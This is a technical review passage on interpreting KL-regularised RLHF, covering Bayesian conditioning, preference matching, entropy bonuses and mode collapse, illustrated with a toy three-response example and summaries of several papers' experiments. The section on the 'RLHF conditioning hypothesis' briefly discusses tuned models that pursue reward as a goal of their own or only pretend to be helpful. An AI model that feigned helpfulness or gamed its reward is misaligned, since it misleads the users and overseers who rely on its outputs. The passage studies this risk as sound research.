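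In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this difference. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen comparison response. They show that KL-penalised training produces the model conditioned on goodness if the reward is the logarithm of the win probability, but not if it is the usual Bradley-Terry reward. Suppose one response beats the comparison response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the usual reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10, while the logarithm of the win probability multiplies them by 1.01. If the comparison response is already high in quality, a person would see little difference between the two, and the reward network probably cannot measure that difference reliably.

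The distinction also matters when a developer combines several rewards. If the judgements are independent, the sum of two log-probability rewards is the log probability that a response is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues give the example of one response that wins 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another that wins 45% and 99%. The sum of the usual rewards is the same for both, so the tilt leaves their odds unchanged. Conditioning on winning both comparisons multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.8.

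The method was tested on a small PaLM 2 model, using comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the response to beat was at the 85th percentile of the reference model's rewards. At a given KL divergence, models trained on the transformed reward won more often than models trained on the usual one. The experiment supports the Bayesian view as a guide to designing rewards, but it shows that standard RLHF does not condition on this kind of win.

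### Events that would justify the exponential

The optimality event O of Korbak and colleagues has the right probabilities only because they define it that way. Annotators do not report whether a response is optimal, and their comparisons determine only the ratios between the probabilities of O for different responses. Lowering every reward by another 0.69 would give O probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 for A, B and C and leave the posterior unchanged.

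In the Bradley-Terry model, a less artificial event to condition on is beating an opponent far better than any available response. An opponent with a weight of 400 beats even C 99% of the time. A, B and C beat it with probabilities 1/401, 2/402 and 4/404, which are almost exactly in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4. Conditioning the reference model on such a win gives probabilities of 0.376, 0.375 and 0.249, which are close to the distribution tilted by the usual reward and converge to it as the opponent's weight grows without limit.

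Conditioning on agreement with an annotator gives exactly the tuned model's distribution. Suppose an annotator chooses among all three responses by the Luce choice rule, picking A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The reference model independently produces a response. The two agree with probability 1.6/7, or 23%, and when they do, the response is A, B or C with probability 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Conditioning on this agreement would justify the exponential for β = 1. For a real prompt, though, the annotator would have to choose among every text the model could write.

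The interpretation is simpler when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as is common in training on mathematics and programming. The tilt then multiplies the odds of any correct answer against any incorrect one by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Bayes' rule would give the same odds for answers that passed an imperfect checker, if the checker passes correct answers exp(1/β) times as often as incorrect ones. As β approaches zero, the checker becomes perfect and the tilted distribution becomes the reference model conditioned on a correct answer.

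### Counting the same evidence more than once

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent pieces of evidence. If β = 1/k for a whole number k, then exp(r/β) is the product of k copies of exp(r), so this β has the same effect as observing k independent events of the same kind. In the agreement example, β = 0.1 corresponds to ten annotators independently picking the model's response, which gives C a probability of 0.997. At β = 2, the evidence counts as half an observation.

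However, one fitted reward enters the formula ten times, although the developer has not made ten such observations. Wang and colleagues allow the same adjustment in their method by raising the probability of goodness to a power. With a power of ten, conditioning on beating A would give C a probability of 0.65.

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the amount of data determines how far the posterior moves from the prior. In KL-regularised fine-tuning, more comparisons make the estimate of r more accurate, but once it is accurate they have no further effect. A thousand comparisons produce the same tuned model as a million if both lead to the same rewards. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view is of limited help in choosing settings such as β.

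Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which the posterior from one stage of training becomes the prior for the next. This is sound Bayesian practice when each stage uses new evidence about what people want, but training twice with the same reward counts the same comparisons twice.

Fan avoids having to identify an event by calling the optimum a generalised Bayes update and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. A generalised update still multiplies the prior probability of each response by a factor, but the factor can come from any score and need not be the probability of anything. This describes standard RLHF accurately, but it removes the usual reason for trusting a posterior, which is that its probabilities are the right ones for someone who holds the prior and has learned that a particular event occurred.

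### The tuned model as a conditioned predictor

Hubinger and colleagues extend the Bayesian view to a hypothesis about what a tuned network computes. They regard a language model trained on text as a predictor of what text the world will produce. A prompt conditions the predictor, which then infers what sort of situation and writer would have produced the prompt. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that fine-tuning also produces a conditioned predictor, rather than an agent that pursues reward.

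Suppose that half of the answers behind the reference model came from hasty writers and half from careful ones. Hasty writers give A 90% of the time and B 10%. Careful writers give A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Together they produce the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each group's probabilities by the weights 1, 2 and 4 gives a total of 1.1 for the hasty writers and 2.1 for the careful ones. The posterior probability of a careful writer is therefore 2.1/3.2, or about 66%. A conditioned predictor would use this inference in whatever it wrote next, such as a follow-up answer about washing the shirt.

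A network that had only learned to give C more often when asked about stains would have the same probabilities for A, B and C. The formula fits both networks, because it covers only the responses that training rewards. Korbak therefore separates the mathematical result, that the optimum of the objective is a conditioned model, from the stronger hypothesis that networks trained in practice are best understood as conditioned models.

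Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". They describe two ways it could fail. Training might start with a prediction of a helpful person and remove everything except the machinery for pursuing goals. Or the condition might be so complex that a network could more easily encode a simple goal of its own and learn during training what earns reward. They expect a KL penalty to help, since a model that must stay close to the original has to retain its general ability to predict text. But they also observe that tuned models often settle on a narrow range of responses, which the exact posterior would not do, and this suggests there may be other departures.

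Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer may not know what the reward conditions the model on. A reward for helpfulness could condition it on a helpful AI system or on one that pretends to be helpful, since both would score well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has a definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that is impossible, they recommend at least a bounded reward, which limits how far the model can move from its prior.

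### Whether closeness to human text is valuable in itself

A prior should affect the result only if it carries relevant information, and readers of Korbak and colleagues have disagreed about whether the distribution of existing text does. Some object that the best action is seldom random, and that a model should give whichever output looks best given what it knows. They argue that if a user wants ten different suggestions, the developer can reward differences among them, and that closeness to web text is an odd substitute for this. They see the KL penalty only as a useful expedient that keeps the model exploring and the learned reward accurate.

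Defenders of the prior, including Korbak in his thesis, reply that the reward will never be fully correct. Developers find it hard to specify what people want, and a capable model may find unexpected ways to score well. Human text contains a lot of information about human preferences and ways of reasoning, so a model that stays near it should be easier to understand and less likely to do something no person would consider.

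The two sides want different things from a language model. A weather forecaster should spread probability over the possible outcomes, but someone leaving a maze should take the shortest path every time. If the tuned probabilities were beliefs about which answer is best, always giving A or always giving B, which each have probability 0.375, would be right more often than sampling from all three answers. Sampling from the posterior makes sense if the developer wants a faithful predictor of good human answers. If the developer wants the best answer, the imperfect reward is still a reason for caution, but it does not show that multiplying the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward is the right way to be cautious.

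### The theorem and the interpretation

The tilted distribution provably maximises J. When β = 1 and rewards are zero or less, J is also provably the evidence lower bound for the optimality event. Both results hold whether or not the reward measures anything worthwhile.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues for the equivalence, then uses it in reverse, choosing a reward that makes a desired distribution the optimum. For a target p, the reward is β log(p(y)/ref(y)). For example, conditioning on an event with probability 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C makes the three stain responses equally likely. A different event could favour the worst answer. Any distribution over a finite set of responses that the reference model can produce is a posterior for some event, so being a posterior does not make a distribution sensible.

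The interpretation therefore depends on what the prior and the exponential factor represent. When the reward is the log probability of a definite property and β = 1, the tuned distribution is exactly the reference model conditioned on that property. With a Bradley-Terry reward, the developer chooses the strength of the evidence through β, and nobody observed the event whose likelihood the exponential factor is meant to represent. The prior of 0.6 for A reflects how often the reference model gives general advice about stains. Whether that frequency should count in A's favour is a judgement about the model's purpose.

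## The view that the tuned model samples what annotators prefer

Under the Bayesian interpretation, the learned reward is evidence that revises the reference model's probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that the reward also defines a distribution over responses without the reference model, which they call the annotator's implicit preference distribution. It gives response y the probability p*(y), which is different from the tilted distribution π*(y). A model that produced each response with probability p*(y) would sample what annotators prefer. RLHF does not generally produce such a model, and some researchers regard this as a defect.

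### The distribution behind an annotator's choices

The idea comes from psychology. Under the Luce choice rule, a person who chooses between y and y' picks y with probability

p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y'))

Dumoulin and colleagues cite experiments by Sanborn and Griffiths that relied on this rule. People carried out one step of a standard sampling algorithm by repeatedly accepting or rejecting a proposed item. If their choices followed the rule, the accepted items eventually formed a sample from p*.

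The first theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues shows that if the annotator follows the rule and every pair of responses has some chance of being compared, the reward-fitting loss is lowest when r(y) equals log p*(y) plus a constant. This is because the predicted choice rates equal the real ones at the minimum, so r(y) − r(y') equals log p*(y) − log p*(y') for every pair. In the wine-stain example, p* is 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

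The researchers checked the theorem on a simulated annotator who compared numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's p* had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a broad one at 2.5. A small neural network trained on 32,768 comparisons of random pairs learned a reward whose normalised exponential reproduced both peaks.

A developer who wants to sample from p* can skip the separate reward and put log π(y) in its place in the comparison loss:

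−log σ( log π(winner) − log π(loser) )

The probabilities of π must sum to one, which fixes the constant, so the minimum is π = p*. This loss is DPO's with β = 1 and the reference model removed. Inclusive learning from human feedback, an existing method, uses it.

### Tuning multiplies p* by the reference model

RLHF keeps the reference model. Putting r(y) = log p*(y) into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

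π*(y) ∝ ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β)

At β = 1, a response is likely only if both the reference model and the annotator's distribution give it a fair probability. In the example, their product is still higher for A than for C, by three to two. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula in their simulation for β = 1, 4 and 16.

Adjusting β doesn't turn this product into p*. At β = 0.5, B is twice as likely as A, as in p*, but C is only 2.7 times as likely as A instead of four times. Lowering β further corrects the ratio of C to A but makes B too likely relative to A. Dumoulin and colleagues also describe a loss that leads to ref(y)^(1−w) p*(y)^w, a weighted geometric mean (a form of logarithmic pooling) that moves from the reference model to p* as w rises from 0 to 1.

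The phrase "what annotators prefer" can also mean, more simply, the responses that annotators marked as better. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) takes the distribution of these winning responses as its target and calls it "true human preference". This distribution depends on which responses the annotators saw. If both responses in every comparison come from the reference model, response A appears so often that it wins just over half of all comparisons, many of them against another copy of itself.

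| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Winning responses | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.146 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Implicit preference distribution p* | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

Only in the last row do the odds between two responses equal the odds in a direct comparison.

### Other ways an annotator might choose

Inferring p* from comparisons requires an assumption about how the annotator chooses. The second theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues covers a family of such assumptions. In each, the log odds that y beats y' are Ω(y) − Ω(y'), where

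Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y)

and f is positive. The Luce choice rule has f = 1 and g = 0. The theorem states that a model fitted with the annotator's own f and g ends up equal to p*. At the minimum, the annotator's Ω and the model's can differ only by a constant c, which gives p*(y) = π(y) exp(c/f(y)). If c were positive, every p*(y) would exceed π(y) and the two distributions could not both sum to one. A negative c fails in the same way, so c is zero.

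The DPO loss belongs to this family, with f = β and g = −β log ref(y). DPO therefore recovers p* exactly for an annotator who judges each response by the ratio p*(y)/ref(y). Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could describe people who take the original model's fluency for granted and express only improvements on that model in their choices.

Suppose such an annotator has a p* of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 for A, B and C. At β = 1, the annotator chooses according to the ratios of these probabilities to the reference model's, and so picks C over A 80% of the time. A second annotator, who follows the Luce choice rule with weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, chooses at the same rates on every pair. The tuned model matches the first annotator's preferences but not the second's, although their recorded choices are statistically identical.

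An annotator for whom DPO works perfectly is implausible, because the developer chooses β, often after the comparisons are complete. At β = 0.1, the same choices would imply a p* that gives C a probability of 0.997. An annotator's preferences cannot depend on a setting that someone else chose later, so the assumption can be true for at most one value of β.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the related assumption that the odds of choosing y over y' equal the ratio of their target probabilities, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1 this is the Luce choice rule, and C has a target probability of 0.57. With γ = 0.5 the target ratios are the squares of the comparison odds, so C's target probability is 0.76. Both values of γ fit the comparisons perfectly, so the developer has to choose γ by other means.

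### An annotator who wants long texts but picks short ones

The Luce choice rule gives odd results when texts differ in length. A long text nearly always has a lower probability than a short one, because its probability is a product of more token probabilities. Suppose a model writes long texts 99% of the time, spread evenly over 10^30 texts, and short texts 1% of the time, spread evenly over 10^10. Each short text then has a probability of 10^−12, and each long one about 10^−30. An annotator who followed the Luce rule with these probabilities as p* would almost always choose a short text over a long one, even though 99% of samples from p* would be long.

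Dumoulin and colleagues found this effect with real sentences. They trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as the p* of a synthetic annotator. Under the Luce choice rule, this annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons. The researchers consider this behaviour unrealistic and note that people in real feedback data slightly favour longer responses.

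Their remedy replaces p*(y) in the choice rule with p*(y)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in y. The synthetic annotator then preferred the short sentences only 5% of the time. This rule also belongs to the family in the second theorem, so a developer can recover p* by using the same rule in the loss.

The correction greatly changes the distribution inferred from a given set of comparisons. If A, B and C were all ten tokens long, odds of four to one for C over A would imply a ratio of 4^10 in p*, or about a million to one. C would have 99.9% of the probability, compared with 57% under the Luce choice rule. The same choices are thus consistent with very different distributions over complete texts, and the experiments with synthetic annotators cannot show which is right for people. Dumoulin and colleagues call this an empirical question, and add that p* may not be a good distribution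 for a model to follow.

### Preference matching as a requirement

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should follow it. They define preference matching as the requirement that

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y'))

where the sum runs over all responses. Under the Luce choice rule the right-hand side is p*. One of their examples is a restaurant chain that is deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers favour the vegan dish by 90% to 10% or the meat dish by 80% to 20%, and a model that distorted these proportions could mislead the company. They apply the requirement only to prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste. A question about a wine stain may have a best answer, so the running example illustrates the arithmetic better than the case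 for matching.

Their objection to the KL penalty is that it brings in the reference model's own leanings. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another by 70% to 30%, and the reference model gives the two in a ratio of 90 to 10. At β = 1, the odds multiply:

(90/10) × (70/30) = 21

The tuned model therefore gives the first response about 95% of the time and the second about 5%. If the reference ratio were 10 to 90 instead, the tuned model would give the response that most annotators prefer only 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward matches the annotators' preferences perfectly. They also prove that replacing the KL divergence with another member of a broad family, the f-divergences, does not remove it.

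On the Bayesian view, 95 to 5 is the correct combination of a prior and evidence. It is a bias only if the reference model's frequencies should not influence answers to questions of taste. Those frequencies come from training text and demonstrations, and nobody chose them to represent the people whose tastes are in question, so the objection has some merit here.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of the two responses almost no probability, and the tuned model almost never produces it, even though some people prefer it. They looked for this in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference model's relative probability for a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward predicted much more even choices. They suspect that differences in response length are part of the reason.

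This measurement compares single texts. Two wordings of the same opinion can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so extreme ratios between texts do not show that a model leaves out minority opinions. Testing that would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express each opinion.

### Why matching requires an entropy term with weight one

Xiao and colleagues also asked which penalties or bonuses would lead to preference matching. They started with the objective

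E[ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

where R is an unknown function of the response's own probability. To maximise this while keeping the probabilities summed to one, we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) R'(π(y)) + λ = 0

If the solution is to match preferences, r(y) must equal log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and writing π for the probability leaves

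R(π) + π R'(π) = −log π + constant

R has to work for any set of rewards, so the equation must hold at every probability π. The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The average of C₁ is a constant. The average of C₂/π(y) is also a constant, since each response contributes π(y) × C₂/π(y) = C₂, so neither term affects which distribution is best. The average of the remaining term, −log π(y), is the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The entropy's weight must be exactly one, because a weight of w gives probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/w).

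The result still holds if R may differ between responses, but only C₂ can then vary. The KL penalty generally does not fit this form because it adds β log ref(y) to the objective. It fits only if β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. Preference matching is therefore a special case of the tilted distribution, with β = 1 and a uniform reference distribution.

### Experiments on small models in 2024

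Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, both small models even in 2024, on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On OPT-1.3B, the pure method produced unreadable text, with a perplexity of about 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of each token, so the model was in effect choosing each token from more than two thousand options. The pure method did much better on Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 for ordinary RLHF.

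The researchers attribute the failure to the huge number of meaningless texts, on which the reward is unreliable. They therefore used the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty with a weight of one below it. With a threshold of 0.2 in the example, A and B keep their weights of 1 and 2, but C's weight of 4 is multiplied by its reference probability of 0.1. The resulting probabilities are 0.29 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.12 for C. B is twice as likely as A, as matching requires, but C, the response annotators like best, is now the least likely.

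To measure success, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each test prompt. They calculated the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for the pair and the choice rates that the reward predicts, then averaged over prompts. A perfect match would score zero. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the method with a threshold scored 1.57 and ordinary RLHF scored 2.23. On OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, the scores were 0.68 and 1.16, respectively.

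These are improvements of 29% and 41%, but the cause is uncertain. Average answer length rose from 108 tokens to 254 on Llama-2-7B and from 110 to 229 on OPT-1.3B. Texts of different lengths tend to have extreme probability ratios, so part of the improvement may come from answers of more similar length. Measured entropy also fell in both cases, although the added term was meant to raise it. The thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.5, and hardly any complete answer of a hundred tokens has a probability that high. So the method presumably applied them to single tokens, which the theorem on complete responses does not cover.

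### Later tests

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, kept the reference model but weakened its influence. The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely, and β sets the weight of both. They gave entropy its own weight, α, which leads to the optimum

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

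When α = β, this is the usual tilted distribution. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the three stain responses have probabilities of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, close to the 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 that exact matching would give. Ordinary fine-tuning at β = 0.1 would produce C 99.7% of the time.

Their main complaint is about small values of β, which are common in practice. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both equally often, a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same to happen with synonyms when people have no strong preference between them. If people are split exactly evenly, however, tuning doesn't change the reference odds. With equal reference odds and β = 0.1, a 55 to 45 split in preferences becomes an 88 to 12 split in the model's responses.

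Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, another small model. The method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity, on all nine pairs of measures, than the usual way of adding variety, flattening each token's probabilities after training. On difficult school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, it solved 10% more than ordinary DPO. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

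The method worked best overall with α somewhere between β and 1, rather than with near-proportional sampling, and quality declined as α rose further. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy data may be one reason. Raters in the study's dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. Giving extra weight to the majority would then filter out mistakes.

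This possibility weakens the case for preference matching. If an annotator picks A over C one time in five through inattention, a model that gives A in the corresponding proportion reproduces the inattention. If one person in five really prefers A, the same proportion represents a minority. The choice rates are identical in the two cases, so a developer needs other information, such as whether the same annotator chooses the same way again. (Disagreement between annotators raises further problems, including whether any single p* can describe them.)

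*Beyond RLHF* derives a similar objective from a statistical argument. As the comparisons accumulate, they should count for more and the reference model for less. With a fixed β, the tuned model never reaches the annotators' target distribution, and if β shrinks toward zero, the model eventually always gives the top response. Adding an entropy term with weight γ solves this, because β can then shrink to zero without concentrating the model on one response. In a simulation with a known target distribution, the error of ordinary RLHF stopped falling as the data grew, even with the best β for each amount of data, while the error with the entropy term approached zero.

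On a summarisation task, the entropy term made little difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human ones. The rate was 73% with the term and 72% without it for Pythia 2.8B, and 84% with it and 82% without it for Pythia 6.9B. These rates measure summary quality. They are weak evidence about whether the model matches the distribution of annotators' preferences, since a model that always wrote its best summary would also win often.

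Methods that don't use a reward may also be unable to achieve preference matching. In game-theoretic training, two models are each trained to produce responses that annotators prefer to the other's. In the example, the best strategy is to always give C, because annotators prefer it to each alternative more than half the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues considered games whose payoff is some other function of the choice rate in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025). They proved that no smooth function guarantees a unique solution that matches preferences, even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

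### Several wordings of one answer

Exact matching also assigns probability to each text separately, even when several texts give the same answer, which is what people care about. If response C has two wordings that annotators like equally, each with a weight of 4, the weights become 1, 2, 4 and 4. The total probability of C under exact matching then rises from 4/7 to 8/11, and its odds relative to A double from 4:1 to 8:1, although nobody's preferences have changed.

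The tilted distribution does not change in this way. As with the thousand wordings of general advice earlier, an answer keeps its total probability if the reference model divides that answer's original probability among its wordings, evenly or not. The table gives each answer's total probability at β = 1, with the rewards held fixed.

| Wordings | Matching: A | Matching: B | Matching: C | Tilted: A | Tilted: B | Tilted: C |
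|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Two of C | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.727 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| A thousand of A | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

In the last row, exact matching gives the least popular answer 99.4% of the time because there are so many ways to phrase it.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the unreadable text from OPT-1.3B. Its vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if the odds favoured C over each one by a billion to one, their combined weight would be about 10^85 times C's, so a model that matched such a reward perfectly would almost never write a sentence.

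The problem comes from the Luce choice rule, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this fails for language, using three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" ties with each of the other words in a direct comparison. Under the rule, a person who sees all three would then choose "dog" only a third of the time, even though adding a synonym for "cat" should not change how many people prefer dogs. A model fitted directly to p* would therefore answer "cat" or "feline" two times out of three.

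Xu and colleagues report that inclusive learning, which fits p* directly, can fail badly for this reason even with ordinary pairwise data. They found the flaw much less pronounced in the standard procedure, which fits a reward to pairs and then optimises it. But the standard procedure also failed when annotators chose from four responses, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The learned reward favoured GPT-3.5 even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers. If 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and divide their choices evenly among its three responses, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

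A defender of preference matching could apply the requirement to meanings, counting each answer once however it is worded. This requires deciding which texts give the same answer. Two remedies for a wine stain might count as two answers or as two versions of response B, and the probabilities would depend on that choice. Xiao and colleagues avoid the question with a threshold that uses the reference model to determine which texts count, but this restores some of the reference model's influence, which they wanted to remove.

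The tilted distribution avoids this problem with wordings only because of the reference model. The total for C stays at 0.25 because the reference model produces C one time in ten both before and after the split. The annotators' comparisons don't show whether one in ten was a reasonable starting point. The calculation also assumes that the rewards stay fixed. Halpern and colleagues warn that the responses sampled for comparison may include many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies can affect the learned reward.

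## The view that the objective concentrates the model on few responses

Reward fine-tuning often leaves a model with less variety in its answers, which researchers call mode collapse. They usually blame faults in training, such as too little exploration of alternatives. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a perfect optimiser would often produce the same result. They find that, with commonly used settings, the tilted distribution often does not give high probability to every response with a high reward.

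### Small differences in reward

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their odds after tuning are exp(reward difference/β). A reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of 1.1 to one at β = 1 and 2.7 to one at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the odds are about 10^43 to one.

Suppose the reference model gives a second version of response C just as often as C itself, but the second version's reward is 0.1 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer C in only 52.5% of comparisons between the two. A model tuned at β = 0.001 would still never give the second version in practice.

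### Correct answers with equal rewards

When a program rewards every correct answer with 1 and every incorrect one with 0, the odds between any two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model at every β, as they do for any two responses with equal rewards. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. Neither a weaker penalty nor more exploration evens out these odds, because the optimum itself has them.

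Rare correct answers therefore stay rare, but the tilt does not make them rarer relative to the common ones. Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the two correct answers approach 94% and 6%, so each becomes about three times as likely. Only the wrong answers disappear, and the ratio between the correct ones stays at 15 to 1, as it was in the reference model.

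### The β at which two responses are equally likely

When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, there is one value of β that makes them equally likely. Setting the tuned odds of y against y' to one and taking logarithms gives

log(ref(y)/ref(y')) = (r(y') − r(y))/β

and therefore

β = (r(y') − r(y)) / log(ref(y)/ref(y'))

The threshold β is log 4 / log 6 for A and C (the 0.77 found earlier), 1 for A and B, and 0.63 for B and C. Above a pair's threshold, the response with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it the response with the higher reward is more likely. Since the three thresholds differ, no single β makes A, B and C equally likely.

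GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. Two of the high-reward outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The predicted threshold for β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and in the simulation, which of the two outputs was more likely changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. If the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero, so no positive β can make the two responses equally likely.

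### Raising the reward of good but rare responses

To balance such responses, GX-Chen and colleagues solve the same condition for the reward instead of β. In their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a minimum reward for a good response. Among the responses that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

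r(z) + β log(ref(z)/ref(y))

and the other responses keep their original rewards. Multiplying ref(y) by the exponential of this new reward over β gives ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). That product is the same for every good response, so all of them are equally likely at the optimum.

If the minimum in the wine-stain example is 0.69, B and C count as good and B is the anchor. At β = 0.1, C's new reward is 0.69 + 0.1 × log 3, or 0.80. The tuned model then gives B and C just under 50% each and A about 0.1%. Without the adjustment, C would have 99.7%.

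The adjustment lowered C's reward here from 1.39 to 0.80 because the method ignores differences in reward above the minimum, so annotators' two-to-one preference for C over B no longer affects the result. Checked answers have no such preference, and the method only raises their rewards. The method also balances probability across individual texts, so if B had two good wordings, B would have twice C's total probability. Exact preference matching has the same weakness.

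GX-Chen and colleagues first tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs, which covered several values of β and random seeds, ended up giving a single answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the model already favoured before this training. With the adjusted reward, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

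This experiment supports the remedy better than the explanation. Answers 1 and 2 had the same reward, so the odds between them at the optimum equal their odds under the reference model, which were the same in every run. Runs that ended with only 1 and runs that ended with only 2 cannot both have reached the optimum, so something in the training process must have added to the concentration.

In a second test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended requests and scored it on new prompts with a different reward model. They also estimated how many of ten answers to each prompt were really distinct. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The last row uses a KL penalty with its two distributions swapped.

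| Training | Training reward | Reward from second model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard error for distinct answers is about 0.25, so the gain of 0.26 over RLOO with the usual penalty could be due to chance. The gain with the reversed penalty is clearer. A measure based on similarity of meaning did not improve over GRPO or RLOO with either penalty.

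The third test was a search for drug-like molecules with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules with a reward above 0.80, and an established method found 6,569. On a more restrictive task with a cutoff of 0.85, MARA found 1,235 and the established method found 1,098. But with a different parameter setting, the established method found 1,488 on that task, more than MARA found with any of the three settings tried.

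### Reversing the penalty

A common explanation for mode collapse blames the direction of the KL divergence. Minimising KL(π || π*) can make a model settle on one part of its target, but only if the model cannot represent the whole of it. For a flexible model, GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty to KL(ref || π) changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

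where Λ is a constant larger than every reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 0.1, this gives A 4.3%, B 4.3% and C 91.4%. The result is less extreme than the usual 99.7% for C because, at small β, the probability of an inferior response shrinks in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, however, so they still keep their reference odds.

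### Comparisons that always go one way

A developer can normally limit concentration by raising β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes data for which this does not work. Suppose C wins every recorded comparison with A. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that C wins less than 100% of the time for any finite difference in reward, so a larger difference always fits the data better. The fitted difference therefore grows without limit, and so does exp(difference/β) for any β. A's tuned probability falls to zero, although the reference model gives A 60% of the time.

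Annotators seldom all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their comparisons will often be unanimous. If annotators choose C over A 80% of the time, three comparisons will all go to C about half the time. With so many possible responses, annotators may compare a given pair only once, which always gives a unanimous result.

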